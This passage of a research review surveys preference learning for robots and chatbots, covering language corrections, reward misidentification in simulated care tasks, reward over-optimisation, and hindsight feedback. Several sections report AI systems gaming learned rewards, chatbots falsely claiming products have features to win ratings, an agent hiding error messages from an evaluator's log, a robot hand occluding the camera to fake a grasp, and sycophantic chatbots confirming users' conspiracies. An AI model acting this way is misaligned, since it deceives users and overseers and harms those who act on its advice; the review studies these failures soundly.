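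The longer account adds a third study with ten people, in which the robot chose the most informative motion to show next. Questionnaire scores were 8.3% higher than when the robot showed motions at random, but the improvement in the robot's motions was not statistically significant. The robot had only 32 motions to choose from and 20 to show, so the two methods would have shown many of the same ones.

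Participants in these studies never touched the robot, as their instructions made clear. Both the comments and the choices were responses to a motion that the person had watched and the robot had recorded. The advantage of comments over choices therefore comes from the form of the answer, and it points to a weakness of pairwise comparisons rather than of text. A person who reads two chatbot answers could also write what is wrong with one of them.

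### Stating a preference compared with showing it

Words have a further advantage if the person knows what they want and can say it. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues measured how much worse a household robot's planner performs when it has to infer a preference from behaviour. Someone who says "prepare an apple" might want it washed, cut, or left on a particular table. The researchers built a benchmark of 5,000 test cases in simulated homes and offices, covering 290 such preferences. In each case, an AI model receives three recordings of earlier behaviour and a new instruction that leaves out the preference.

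The recordings are demonstrations and contain no corrections, so a model has to detect patterns in them, for example that the fruit always goes to the sink before the table. Xu and colleagues compared three conditions: the model planned directly from the recordings, wrote down the preference it inferred before planning, or received the correct preference in words. They scored each plan by the number of steps that would have to be added, removed or replaced to match the correct plan.

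| Model and type of preference | Directly from recordings | Inferred preference written first | Correct preference supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, handling and placement | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro, order of tasks | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |
| GPT-5.5, handling and placement | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5, order of tasks | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |

The correct plans averaged about 16 steps for handling and placement, and about 36 for the order of tasks. Gemini worked from video, while GPT-5.5 received an error-free written record of the scene and the actions.

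Supplying the preference removed almost every error when it concerned how to handle objects or where to put them. Writing down an inferred preference roughly halved the errors compared with planning directly. Most of that gain came from prompting the model to think about the preference, and writing it down added a smaller, consistent improvement.

Xu and colleagues conclude that inferring preferences is the main bottleneck. This fits the results for handling and placement better than those for task order. On task order, a model that had already written down its inferred preference improved only modestly when given the correct one. Gemini's score went from 12.57 to 10.24 (lower is better), so most of its remaining errors came from planning a long sequence rather than from inferring the wrong preference.

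The recordings also helped less with some preferences than the overall results suggest. For handling and placement, GPT-5.5 named the right preference 92% of the time with the recordings and 82% without them, since it could often guess, for example, that eggs go in the fridge. For the order of tasks, its accuracy fell from 78% to 19% without them, because general knowledge isn't enough to tell whether someone tidies the room before or after eating. Behaviour is most valuable where people differ and there is no sensible default. For the same reason, QuickLAP's success with "Be careful" would probably be harder to repeat for personal tastes.

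Moving to a different room made the task harder, especially for models that worked from video. Gemini's accuracy on the order of tasks dropped from 68% to 52%, and GPT-5.5's from 87% to 78%. Xu and colleagues suggest that video models partly tie the preference to the room where they observed it. This is plausible, but no language model was tested in both the video and written-record conditions, so differences between the models could also contribute.

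In the condition with a supplied preference, the words came from the benchmark's own labels, which were exact and complete, and the recorded behaviour followed scripts written for those same labels. No human took part in the comparison. Real people may describe a preference badly, as QuickLAP's drivers did, so the benchmark gives an upper limit on what a clear statement could add.

### Words for the features, demonstrations for the weights

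QuickLAP can only change the weights of features the robot already has, so it can't learn from a sentence about anything else. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* addresses this limitation by using words to change the list of features, and then demonstrations to set the weights.

Its method, FLEX, uses a language model to make three kinds of change to a robot's features. Suppose a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" to a robot that already tracks its distance from a bowl. FLEX adds a feature for distance from the laptop, including the code that computes it. It then generalises the feature to all electronic devices, so that the robot also avoids a phone it meets later. Finally, it removes the bowl feature, which is irrelevant to the correction.

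The researchers tested whether all three kinds of change were necessary in a small grid world, scoring behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). When a scenario required all three, FLEX scored 0.99. A method that only adds features scored 0.69, and one that starts with a long list and only removes features scored 0.83. Asking the language model to rewrite the whole list in one step scored 0.78, so FLEX's advantage came partly from dividing the problem up.

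Twelve people then typed corrections for simulated arms carrying coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball. They rated FLEX significantly better at doing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences than the method that only adds features. Its advantage over the method that only removes features was significant only for understanding intent.

These results support using words to tell a robot what matters, but they don't compare words with demonstrations, because every method received both. When the researchers tested the participants' sentences with recordings from a physical arm, experts had supplied the demonstrations, so the participants never taught the weights.

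This division of labour also discards information. "Stay even further away from the laptop" expresses how strong a preference is, but FLEX uses it only to decide whether the laptop belongs on the list. QuickLAP would try to turn the same sentence into a larger weight. FLEX also relies on common sense to decide how broadly to apply a correction, which the researchers acknowledge fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. For example, a user may want the robot to avoid one laptop because it is borrowed, but not mind coffee near their own phone.

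### Learning from the person's own part of the task

Corrections, comments and choices all take a person's attention away from the task. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a signal that requires no extra effort from the person. In their laboratory at Yale University, people assembled pizzas while a robot passed them ingredients. Participants could press buttons to give explicit feedback on the robot's actions. The robot also used their work on the pizza as implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that reveals a preference without being intended to teach.

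The method assumes that the same weights govern what people do and what they want the robot to do, so people's actions and their judgments of the robot's actions both fit the Boltzmann-rational model. When a person takes an action, the robot treats it as better than the other actions the person could have taken then. Approval means that the robot's action was better than all the alternatives, while disapproval means only that at least one alternative was better. If the robot had three possible actions with equal reward, the model would give approval a probability of 1/3 and disapproval 2/3. Approval is less likely in this case, so it gives more information about the weights.

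In simulation, combining button presses with the person's own actions improved the robot's estimate of the person's preferences. Candon and colleagues report a similar trend with real users, though they word this result more cautiously. The experiment adds support for combining signals, but it used no sentences, so it doesn't show whether words in particular help.

The central assumption could also fail in ordinary cases. People may do something themselves because they enjoy it or because it is within reach, and still want the robot to work differently. For example, a person may place the toppings slowly because they are careful by habit, but still want the robot to deliver the ingredients quickly.

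### What each experiment varied

The experiments all vary something that could be described as "physical interaction versus language", but they change different parts of it.

| Experiment | Channel | Timing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuickLAP, main comparison | Varied: the learner used the correction, the words or both | Same | Nearly the same: "language only" still included the effects of the correction |
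| QuickLAP, words without context | Same | Same | Varied: the language model did or didn't receive the feature changes and current weights |
| Comments against choices | Varied: a typed comment or a choice | Always after watching, but one motion for a comment and two for a choice | Same kind of recorded motion |
| *Inferring the Unspoken* | Varied: a stated preference or recorded behaviour | Not tested | Varied separately: video or a written record, and the same room or a new one |
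| FLEX | Same | Same | Same: only the way the robot edited its features varied |
| Pizza assembly | Varied: buttons, the person's own actions or both | Not separated: a button judges the robot's action, while the person's own action is part of the work | Same |

None of these experiments changes only the timing of feedback, by asking for the same kind before and after the person learns the outcome. They also don't compare a push on a real robot's arm with a sentence from someone who watched the same motion. The strongest result for combining signals comes from QuickLAP, in which 15 drivers used a steering wheel on a simulated road.

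## Simulated care tasks where accurate preference models fail in use

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found reward misidentification (accurate predictions but bad behaviour) in three simulated physical tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. Data from physical tasks records positions, speeds and forces that a text rating leaves out, but this extra information did not prevent the problem.

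### Accurate rewards, failed tasks

Tien and colleagues first trained a robot on each task's true reward, a formula supplied with the simulator. They then had it repeat the task with some of its actions replaced by random ones, which produced motions ranging from skilled to useless. For the largest dataset, they paired 324 motions in every possible way and used the true reward to mark the better one in each of the 52,326 pairs. They trained a neural network to infer a reward from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry formula, then trained a new robot for a million steps to maximise this learned reward.

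| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Too little training doesn't explain the failures. In the feeding task, the robot trained on the learned reward averaged 277 on that reward, while the robot trained on the true reward averaged only 124. On the true reward, they averaged −27 and 129, respectively. The learned reward ranked nearly every test pair correctly but ranked these two robots in the wrong order.

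The error came from the direction of approach. In nearly all the training motions, the spoon came towards the mouth from in front of the face. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward had picked up the signed distance, which is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. A simplified version shows the difference:

| Position of the spoon | Score for being close | Score for a low signed distance |
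|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind | −10 | +10 |

The two scores are identical in front of the face, so comparing motions there cannot distinguish them. The second score keeps rising behind the mouth, and the optimised robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

The other robots exploited different errors. In the reaching data, fast-moving arms had slightly higher rewards on average, so the reaching robot folded its arm and spun it much faster than in any training motion. The scratching robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch, because the learned reward favoured movement in two of the robot's joints.

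### Why the test missed the error

Tien and colleagues tested each reward on 1,770 comparisons between motions they had kept out of training. They had generated these motions the same way as the training motions, so the spoon approached from the front in both. The test therefore measured how well the reward ranked familiar kinds of motion, but the robot searched for any motion that scored higher, including unfamiliar ones.

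Many of the test pairs were probably easy too, since they compared a skilled motion with a largely random one. The reward learned for the reaching task correctly scored an arm that reached the target above one that folded up, but it scored an arm that folded up and spun higher than both.

Higher accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't reliably lead to better robot behaviour. Some preference models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. More data helped with feeding, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326, but success in itch scratching never passed about 1%.

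### Distractors, noise, network size and hidden information

Tien and colleagues varied several parts of the set-up to find out what made the problem worse. Distractor features, which have no effect on the true reward, greatly reduced performance in the reaching task. Performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors, and removing them all improved it drastically. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, because the learner's error there was in how the spoon's position relative to the mouth affects the true reward.

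Label errors also did more harm than test accuracy indicated. In one condition, the simulated judge made mistakes in the Boltzmann pattern, mislabelling only about 3% of comparisons. Test accuracy matched or exceeded that of the error-free version, but the robot performed far worse. Because each pair had only one label, the learner couldn't gain the extra information that Skalse and colleagues found in such mistakes.

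Larger reward networks gave mixed results. In one comparison, the larger network matched the true reward more closely on the training motions but less closely on the motions the robot produced after optimisation. Results improved steadily with network size only in the feeding task with the largest dataset.

The sharpest drop occurred when the reward model couldn't observe the food. Success in feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information impaired learning the reward from comparisons, not the robot's ability to feed.

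That 97.3% is far above the 60.3% in the main feeding experiment, although both learners had full information. A larger reward network probably explains the gap. The feeding failure therefore seems avoidable with enough data, error-free labels and a well-chosen network. Itch scratching is the stronger result, because more data, a larger network and removing distractors all failed to solve it. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers gave the model a ready-made feature that recorded whether a scratch had occurred.

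No person judged any of these motions or came into contact with a robot. *Assistive Gym* (2019), which introduced the simulator for the two care tasks, describes its "human preferences" as weighted costs that its designers applied across tasks. It counts feeding as successful if at least 75% of the food reaches the mouth. Even the robots trained on the true reward might do worse with real people. When people met the simulated robots in virtual reality in *Assistive VR Gym* (2020), some of the original controllers failed, including one for itch scratching.

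Because of these limits, the experiments are better evidence that the failure can occur than of how often it would occur in practice. They show that physical data alone doesn't prevent the failure, but they don't test physical corrections, since the learner received only comparisons.

### A real arm that opens the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure that is harder to notice because the robot also gets better at its task. The study used Robometer, a reward model that scores a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. When instructed to open the middle drawer, the robot sometimes opened the upper one.

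Training on Robometer's scores in simulation raised success from 17% to 27% of attempts, but also raised wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 25%. Training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete raised success without a clear increase in wrong-drawer failures. Luo and colleagues also ran the trained controllers on a real arm, with 120 attempts for each kind of training. On the arm, Robometer training raised success from 10.8% to 17.5% and wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% to 24.2%.

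Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The overall figure was higher because in most failures the robot achieved very little, which made them easy to recognise.

The training method rewards high scores but penalises the robot for departing from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each motion $\tau$ is

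$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/T}$$

where $r$ is the score and $T$ sets the strength of the penalty. Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61, and the remaining failures about 0.18. With $T$ set to 0.5 for illustration, and every attempt given the average score for its type, successes become 3.6 times as heavy, wrong drawers 3.4 times and other failures 1.4 times. After rescaling, the robot succeeds in 30% of attempts and opens the wrong drawer in 23%, which is close to what happened. Wrong drawers became more common even though they scored slightly below successes, because they mostly replaced attempts that scored much lower.

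A developer can use the same reasoning before training. Luo and colleagues label a few hundred attempts by the untrained robot, then check whether the wrong-object attempts score higher than the outcomes they would replace. The check was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven of them they made the prediction in advance. In one arrangement of a cube-stacking task, it correctly indicated a failure that rose from 20% to 69%.

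However, the check requires examples of the failure. It would probably have missed the feeding error because few, if any, of the original motions went behind the head.

### Whether a live correction would catch the error

Someone watching the spoon miss the mouth would see the mistake, and correcting it then would provide evidence about situations the comparisons left out. The relevant experiments give mixed results, and none of them tested a feeding robot with a person.

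In a first attempt using comparisons, Tien and colleagues ran 50 rounds of updates to both the reward and the robot. They compared ten motions from the latest version of the robot with each other and with earlier motions. Test error stayed very low, but the robot still performed poorly. The researchers describe this result as preliminary, but it suggests that adding examples of the bad behaviour doesn't guarantee that the learner will identify what is wrong with it.

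The choice of comparisons seems to matter. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) repeatedly compared the behaviour produced by a flawed reward with that of a separate reference controller. When the flawed reward ranked a pair wrongly, their method mainly lowered the score of the worse behaviour. For the feeding robot, this would mean comparing a spoon behind the head with an ordinary approach.

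In four simulated problems, including insulin dosing, this method matched or beat all the alternatives by the end of training. Methods that collected labels for the cases where the learned reward was least certain were often unstable. The labels were synthetic here too, and people wrote the flawed rewards by hand. In the insulin task, performance got worse again when optimisation continued long enough.

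Asking better questions about existing recordings looks less promising. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds with deliberate false correlations. In some, an agent carried a glass of water that became still when the agent stopped at its goal, so a learner could mistake still water for the goal. Two standard methods for choosing informative comparisons were often no better than ordinary training. A third, which placed each new motion in a full ranking, did somewhat better, though the statistical evidence was weak. All three methods are limited to questions about motions in the recordings.

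A live correction could cover new motions, but its value depends on when the person steps in. *Q-OIL* (2026), which analyses real people's interventions, reports that people tend to step in when a robot's progress stalls and that their corrections are often imperfect. A spoon moving smoothly past the mouth may not appear to stall until it has already gone too far. In Wang and colleagues' shape-placing experiment, most corrections came in the last tenth of the motion, which would leave very little room near a face.

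The learner must also be able to represent what the correction means. Suppose its only relevant feature is the spoon's signed distance from the mouth, with a single weight. If the person pulls the spoon back from behind the head, the learner can reduce the weight or reverse it. Reversing it would send the spoon away from the face, and no weight makes the mouth the best place to stop. The correction can fix the error only if the learner has a feature for unsigned distance or a model flexible enough to learn one.

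Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, tested more directly whether moving a robot can remove a false correlation. The robot had to learn to avoid a laptop that stood next to a harmless cup. The researchers moved the robot away from the area to show what it should avoid, but none of the models learned that only the laptop mattered. They all heavily penalized the area where the laptop and the cup had first stood.

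The researchers then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop. One of their models learned something close to the right preference, while two others marked too wide an area and a fourth couldn't connect the preference to the laptop. The study shows that a physical correction can leave it unclear which suspected cause matters if it changes those causes together. The researchers produced all the examples themselves, so the study doesn't show whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop.

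Words can also show which feature caused a preference. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained rewards for simulated robots that had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task, the larger cube always had the same colour. When the researchers swapped the colours in the picking task, a reward trained only on comparisons for that task was right 54% of the time. Training on a second task with the opposite colours raised this to 60%, and adding the reason "the cube is larger" raised it to 82%.

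Increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped the models trained without reasons. Accuracy reached 91% with reasons, and 78% when only a quarter of the original comparisons had them. However, a program wrote the reasons, and they always named the right feature. A reason such as "the spoon came closer to the mouth" might not have helped the feeding robot, because a falling signed distance fits that description equally well in its training data.

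### The same failure in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar pattern in text in their work on over-optimisation, published in 2023. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained a second reward model to imitate it. As they optimised a language model to score well on the second model, its score from the fixed model first rose and then fell. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that this happened both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one that the second model scores highest.

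Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how far more comparisons can postpone the decline. They used a judge with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best improvement a language model could reach before over-optimisation set in followed roughly

$$a + b\sqrt{\log M}$$

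where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Under this formula, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about 11% less than going from 3,000 to 30,000 did, at ten times the cost. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the diminishing return. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar limit on fresh feedback. Retraining the reward model repeatedly slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less.

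Accuracy tests can mislead developers of language models as well. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models with comparable benchmark results were each used to train a copy of the same language model. The reward rose steadily for both copies, but while one kept improving, the other's average performance on tasks such as science, coding and following instructions collapsed. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces an accuracy test for reward models, concludes that a good result is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF. The test is a better guide to best-of-n sampling than to RLHF, probably because best-of-n only selects among answers the model would already write.

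Length is a common false correlate in text, as arm speed was in the reaching task. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer. Answer length was much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

Penalising departures from the original behaviour appears to work better for language models than it did for the care robots. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained models of three sizes to write summaries. Training stayed stable with such a penalty, but rewarding varied output instead often led to over-optimisation. When Tien and colleagues penalised a care robot for unfamiliar motions, it performed even worse, apparently because it could exploit errors in the classifier that judged familiarity.

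One likely reason for the difference is that a language model is already competent before RLHF, so staying close to its original behaviour preserves that competence. The robots in the care tasks did not start out competent. The drawer-opening robot did, but Luo and colleagues found that gentler optimisation only slowed the growth in wrong-drawer failures.

The physical errors are also easier to notice than the errors in text. Anyone watching can see that a spoon is behind someone's head, but a padded or one-sided answer can mislead the person judging it.

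## Experiments on text systems before and after the result is known

People who ask a chatbot for advice may not learn for days whether it was any good, and they usually rate it long before then. When a robot feeds someone, that person finds out within seconds whether the spoon reached their mouth. Liang and colleagues isolated this difference in timing with shopping chatbots, and they also trained chatbots to recommend restaurants and online courses.

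### Why an immediate rating rewards raised expectations

A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, a very sharp picture, and asks a shop's chatbot which of three models has it. None does. If the chatbot says so, the customer leaves without a television, but if it claims that the cheapest model has 8K, the customer buys it and leaves pleased. A rating given at that moment favours the false answer, and a developer who trains on such ratings will make false answers more common.

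Liang and colleagues treat the rating as an estimate of the customer's utility, the total reward from what the customer does after the conversation, with later rewards counting for less. Let $EU(s, z; \theta)$ be the expected utility when the world is in state $s$, the conversation has left the customer in state of mind $z$, and the customer's preferences are $\theta$. Foresight and hindsight value are two averages of this quantity:

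$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z; \theta)\big] \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s, z; \theta)\big]$$

The foresight value takes the state of the world from $b$, the customer's own belief after the conversation, while the hindsight value takes it from $P^W$, the belief of a world model that simulates what the purchase will lead to. A language model can serve as the world model if its prompt leaves out the conversation.

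The customer's state of mind appears in both formulas because it affects what the customer buys. It also affects how good the purchase seems, but only in the foresight value. A chatbot can therefore raise its foresight value just by changing what the customer believes.

In the experiments, buying nothing scores 0 and buying an item without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scores 1. The honest answer about the televisions scores 0 both before and after the result is known. If the false answer leaves the customer 90% sure of having found the cheapest 8K model, its foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8, but its hindsight value is −1.

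Hindsight also has to reach far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that if the evaluator sees only the first $N$ steps after the conversation, the estimated difference between two chatbots is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}}{1-\gamma}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$$

where $\gamma$ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the bound is 9 times the range of rewards at $N = 0$, about 3 times at $N = 10$, and a twentieth of it at $N = 50$. Checking a television's resolution takes one step. Finding out whether a data science course led to a job could take years.

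### Shopping advice rated before and after the purchase

In each of the three tasks, the chatbot had a table with the price and eight features of three options. The customer couldn't see the features and had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two competing shops, decided what to buy, and said which shop had served it better. Liang and colleagues collected 10,000 of these comparisons per task for training. The simulated customer gave ordinary feedback straight after the conversations, and hindsight feedback after learning whether the item it had bought met its requirement.

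On a scale from −1 to 1, a small Llama 2 model trained on immediate feedback about shopping earned an average rating of 0.97 and a utility of −0.71. Customers rated its advice highly, but it usually led them to buy the wrong thing. Training on hindsight feedback instead lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. In the restaurant and course tasks, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction and lowered utility.

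A cruder simulation of the outcomes worked nearly as well. Utility was 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model, rather than the 70-billion-parameter one, simulated them. Liang and colleagues argue that this is because errors in the simulation don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by trying to cause them.

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the chatbots on 200 people, who each went through one shopping scenario. Participants received a requirement such as 8K resolution, asked about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. They rated the chatbot, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

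| Measure | Chatbot trained on ordinary feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who saw only the first row would have no reason to choose the second chatbot. For the chatbot trained on ordinary feedback, immediate ratings had no significant correlation with utility (p = 0.47), so a customer's satisfaction did not indicate a good purchase. The correlation was significant for the other chatbot (p = 0.0005).

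The same person gave both ratings of the same conversation, so the drop from 3.74 to 2.65 isolates the effect of timing better than any of the robot experiments do. The study was still a simple case, in which participants had an assigned requirement, read replies written in advance, and spent no money of their own. The requirement was also a fact that anyone could check afterwards, unlike most reasons for liking a restaurant. The simulated customer's preferred shop matched the majority choice of 30 people in all ten scenarios that Liang and colleagues checked, but ten is a small sample.

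The training benefit came from a sentence reporting a fictional outcome for a fictional customer, and the experiment involved only text. So if a robot learns better from people who have watched it finish a task, at least some of the advantage may come from knowing the result, and a text system can get that part without a body.

Physical corrections are often foresight feedback. In Wang and colleagues' shape-placing experiment, people took hold of the robot arm because they expected it to fail. Stepping in early can prevent harm, which hindsight feedback can't do, but it depends on the person's prediction, which the robot's movements influence.

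### When the person sees only part of the result

A chatbot that Liang and colleagues trained on hindsight feedback misled a customer in a way that such feedback would not catch. The customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The chatbot said that only A met the requirement, so the customer bought A and would have found that its racks did adjust. The purchase scored 770/950, or 0.81 out of a possible 1, but the customer would not have learned from the outcome that B was the better buy. In training, the simulated customers learned only about the item they had bought.

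In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse what RLHF learns from people who see only part of what happened. They assume that the person forms a belief about the rest and prefers the option with the higher expected reward under that belief. Under this assumption, standard RLHF trains a system to do what looks best to the person.

In the main example, an AI agent installs software and the evaluator reads only a log. The agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention a program, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose, for illustration, that an installation works half the time, and that a success is worth 2, skipping 0, a visible failure −1 and a hidden failure −2. The result depends on how likely the evaluator thinks it is that the agent hid a failure when the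 log doesn't mention a program.

| What the agent does | True average | How it looks if the evaluator suspects 10% | How it looks if the evaluator suspects 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Skips the program | 0 | −0.2 | −1.2 |

A trusting evaluator trains the agent to hide its errors. With these numbers, the best behaviour also looks best to the evaluator only if their suspicion exceeds 50%.

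Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The system makes the evaluator overestimate it more than the best behaviour would, and looks better as a result. Suspicion also causes a problem, which they call overjustification, in which the system gives up real value so that the evaluator won't underestimate it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting on the details of last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. In their software example, the agent tries to prove that an installation worked by filling the log with messages the evaluator would rather not read.

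Lang and colleagues prove that deceptive inflation and overjustification are the only ways for training to go wrong in this setting. If what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happens, and the behaviour that looks best is not the best behaviour, then the learned behaviour must show at least one of them. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons from an evaluator whose only errors are the wrong belief and Boltzmann noise. Lang and colleagues expect real evaluators to do at least as badly.

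A learner can do better if it knows what the evaluator saw and believed. In four small simulated tests, standard RLHF never found the best behaviour, while a version with this knowledge found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the comparisons lacked the necessary information, because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was prepared to hide errors. Judgements of the logs therefore can't show what the evaluator thinks of an agent that would hide them. Outside a simulation, the developer would also have to find out what each evaluator believes.

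In an early example from robotics, OpenAI researchers developing RLHF in 2017 trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, using people's judgements of video clips. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Lang and colleagues cite this as a case of evaluators misinterpreting what they observed.

The people who judged the hand watched it move and saw how the attempt ended, which is the information physical interaction is supposed to add. They were still wrong because one camera angle didn't show whether the fingers had closed on anything. A person holding the other end of the object would have known at once. Similarly, someone being fed by a robot can feel where the spoon is, while a carer supervising the meal on a screen cannot. In this respect, a customer who has unpacked the television is better placed than either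 the carer or the people who judged the hand.

### Advice that people like too much

The result of personal advice is harder to check than a television's resolution. Chatbots have also often been sycophantic when giving such advice, agreeing with or flattering users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 language models endorsed something a user had done or was considering. Some cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community votes on who was in the wrong. In 2,000 posts where the community had blamed the writer, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

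The study's headline figure is that models affirmed users "49% more often" than humans did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate on the forum posts was zero by design, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher. The 11 models included GPT-4o and several Llama 3 models, which are now old, so these rates may not describe current chatbots.

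The experiments with people are less likely to become outdated. In one experiment from Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, 800 participants each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with either a sycophantic chatbot, which affirmed them, or one that did not. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In two further experiments with imagined conflicts, the effects on participants' judgement were larger. Neither a warmer tone nor the belief that the advice came from a person significantly changed those effects.

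Cheng and colleagues point out that a developer who trains on such ratings will get more flattery. But their experiments ended with the conversation. They measured what people intended to do, not whether anyone apologised or whether the friendship survived. A second rating a month later might fall as sharply as the one for the television.

Evidence from real use suggests that it would fall for some people and not for others. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe kind, distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential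 for any of the three received a thumbs-up more often than average. In a separate test on invented prompts, a reward model built to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more distorting answer higher.

Sharma and colleagues also found a small number of users who reported what happened next. In about 50 cases, users had sent messages to partners, relatives or former partners that the chatbot had drafted or coached them on, and many regretted it immediately. One wrote "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, users had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies that the chatbot had confirmed, and had acted on them by ending relationships, for example, or sending confrontational messages. Most of these users expressed continued belief and no regret, even though some had lost money or friends. (The method can only find regret that a user expresses in the same conversation,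 so it probably misses a good deal.)

Hindsight feedback therefore works only if the result contradicts the false expectation in a way the person will recognise. The shopping experiment met this condition automatically, because a buyer would notice that a screen lacked 8K resolution. Someone who loses a friend may not recognise the mistake if they already believe the friend was part of the plot. A system that collected ratings from these users after the event could learn that confirming conspiracy theories is good advice.

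### Edits as corrections to text

Editing a chatbot's text is much more like pushing a robot arm than rating the text is, because an edit and a push both change what the system has done or is doing, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down does not. When someone rewrites a chatbot's draft email, developers can see the original, the corrected version and a measure of effort, just as a push gives them the planned path, the new path and the force. People also edit because they need the email, whereas developers usually have to pay people to compare answers.

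*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes CIPHER, a system that turns users' edits into written preferences. After each substantial edit, a language model writes a short description of what the user seems to want, such as "bullet points, brief". CIPHER stores the description with the task it came from. When a new task arrives, it finds the most similar earlier tasks, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. The language model doesn't change, and the user can read and correct the descriptions.

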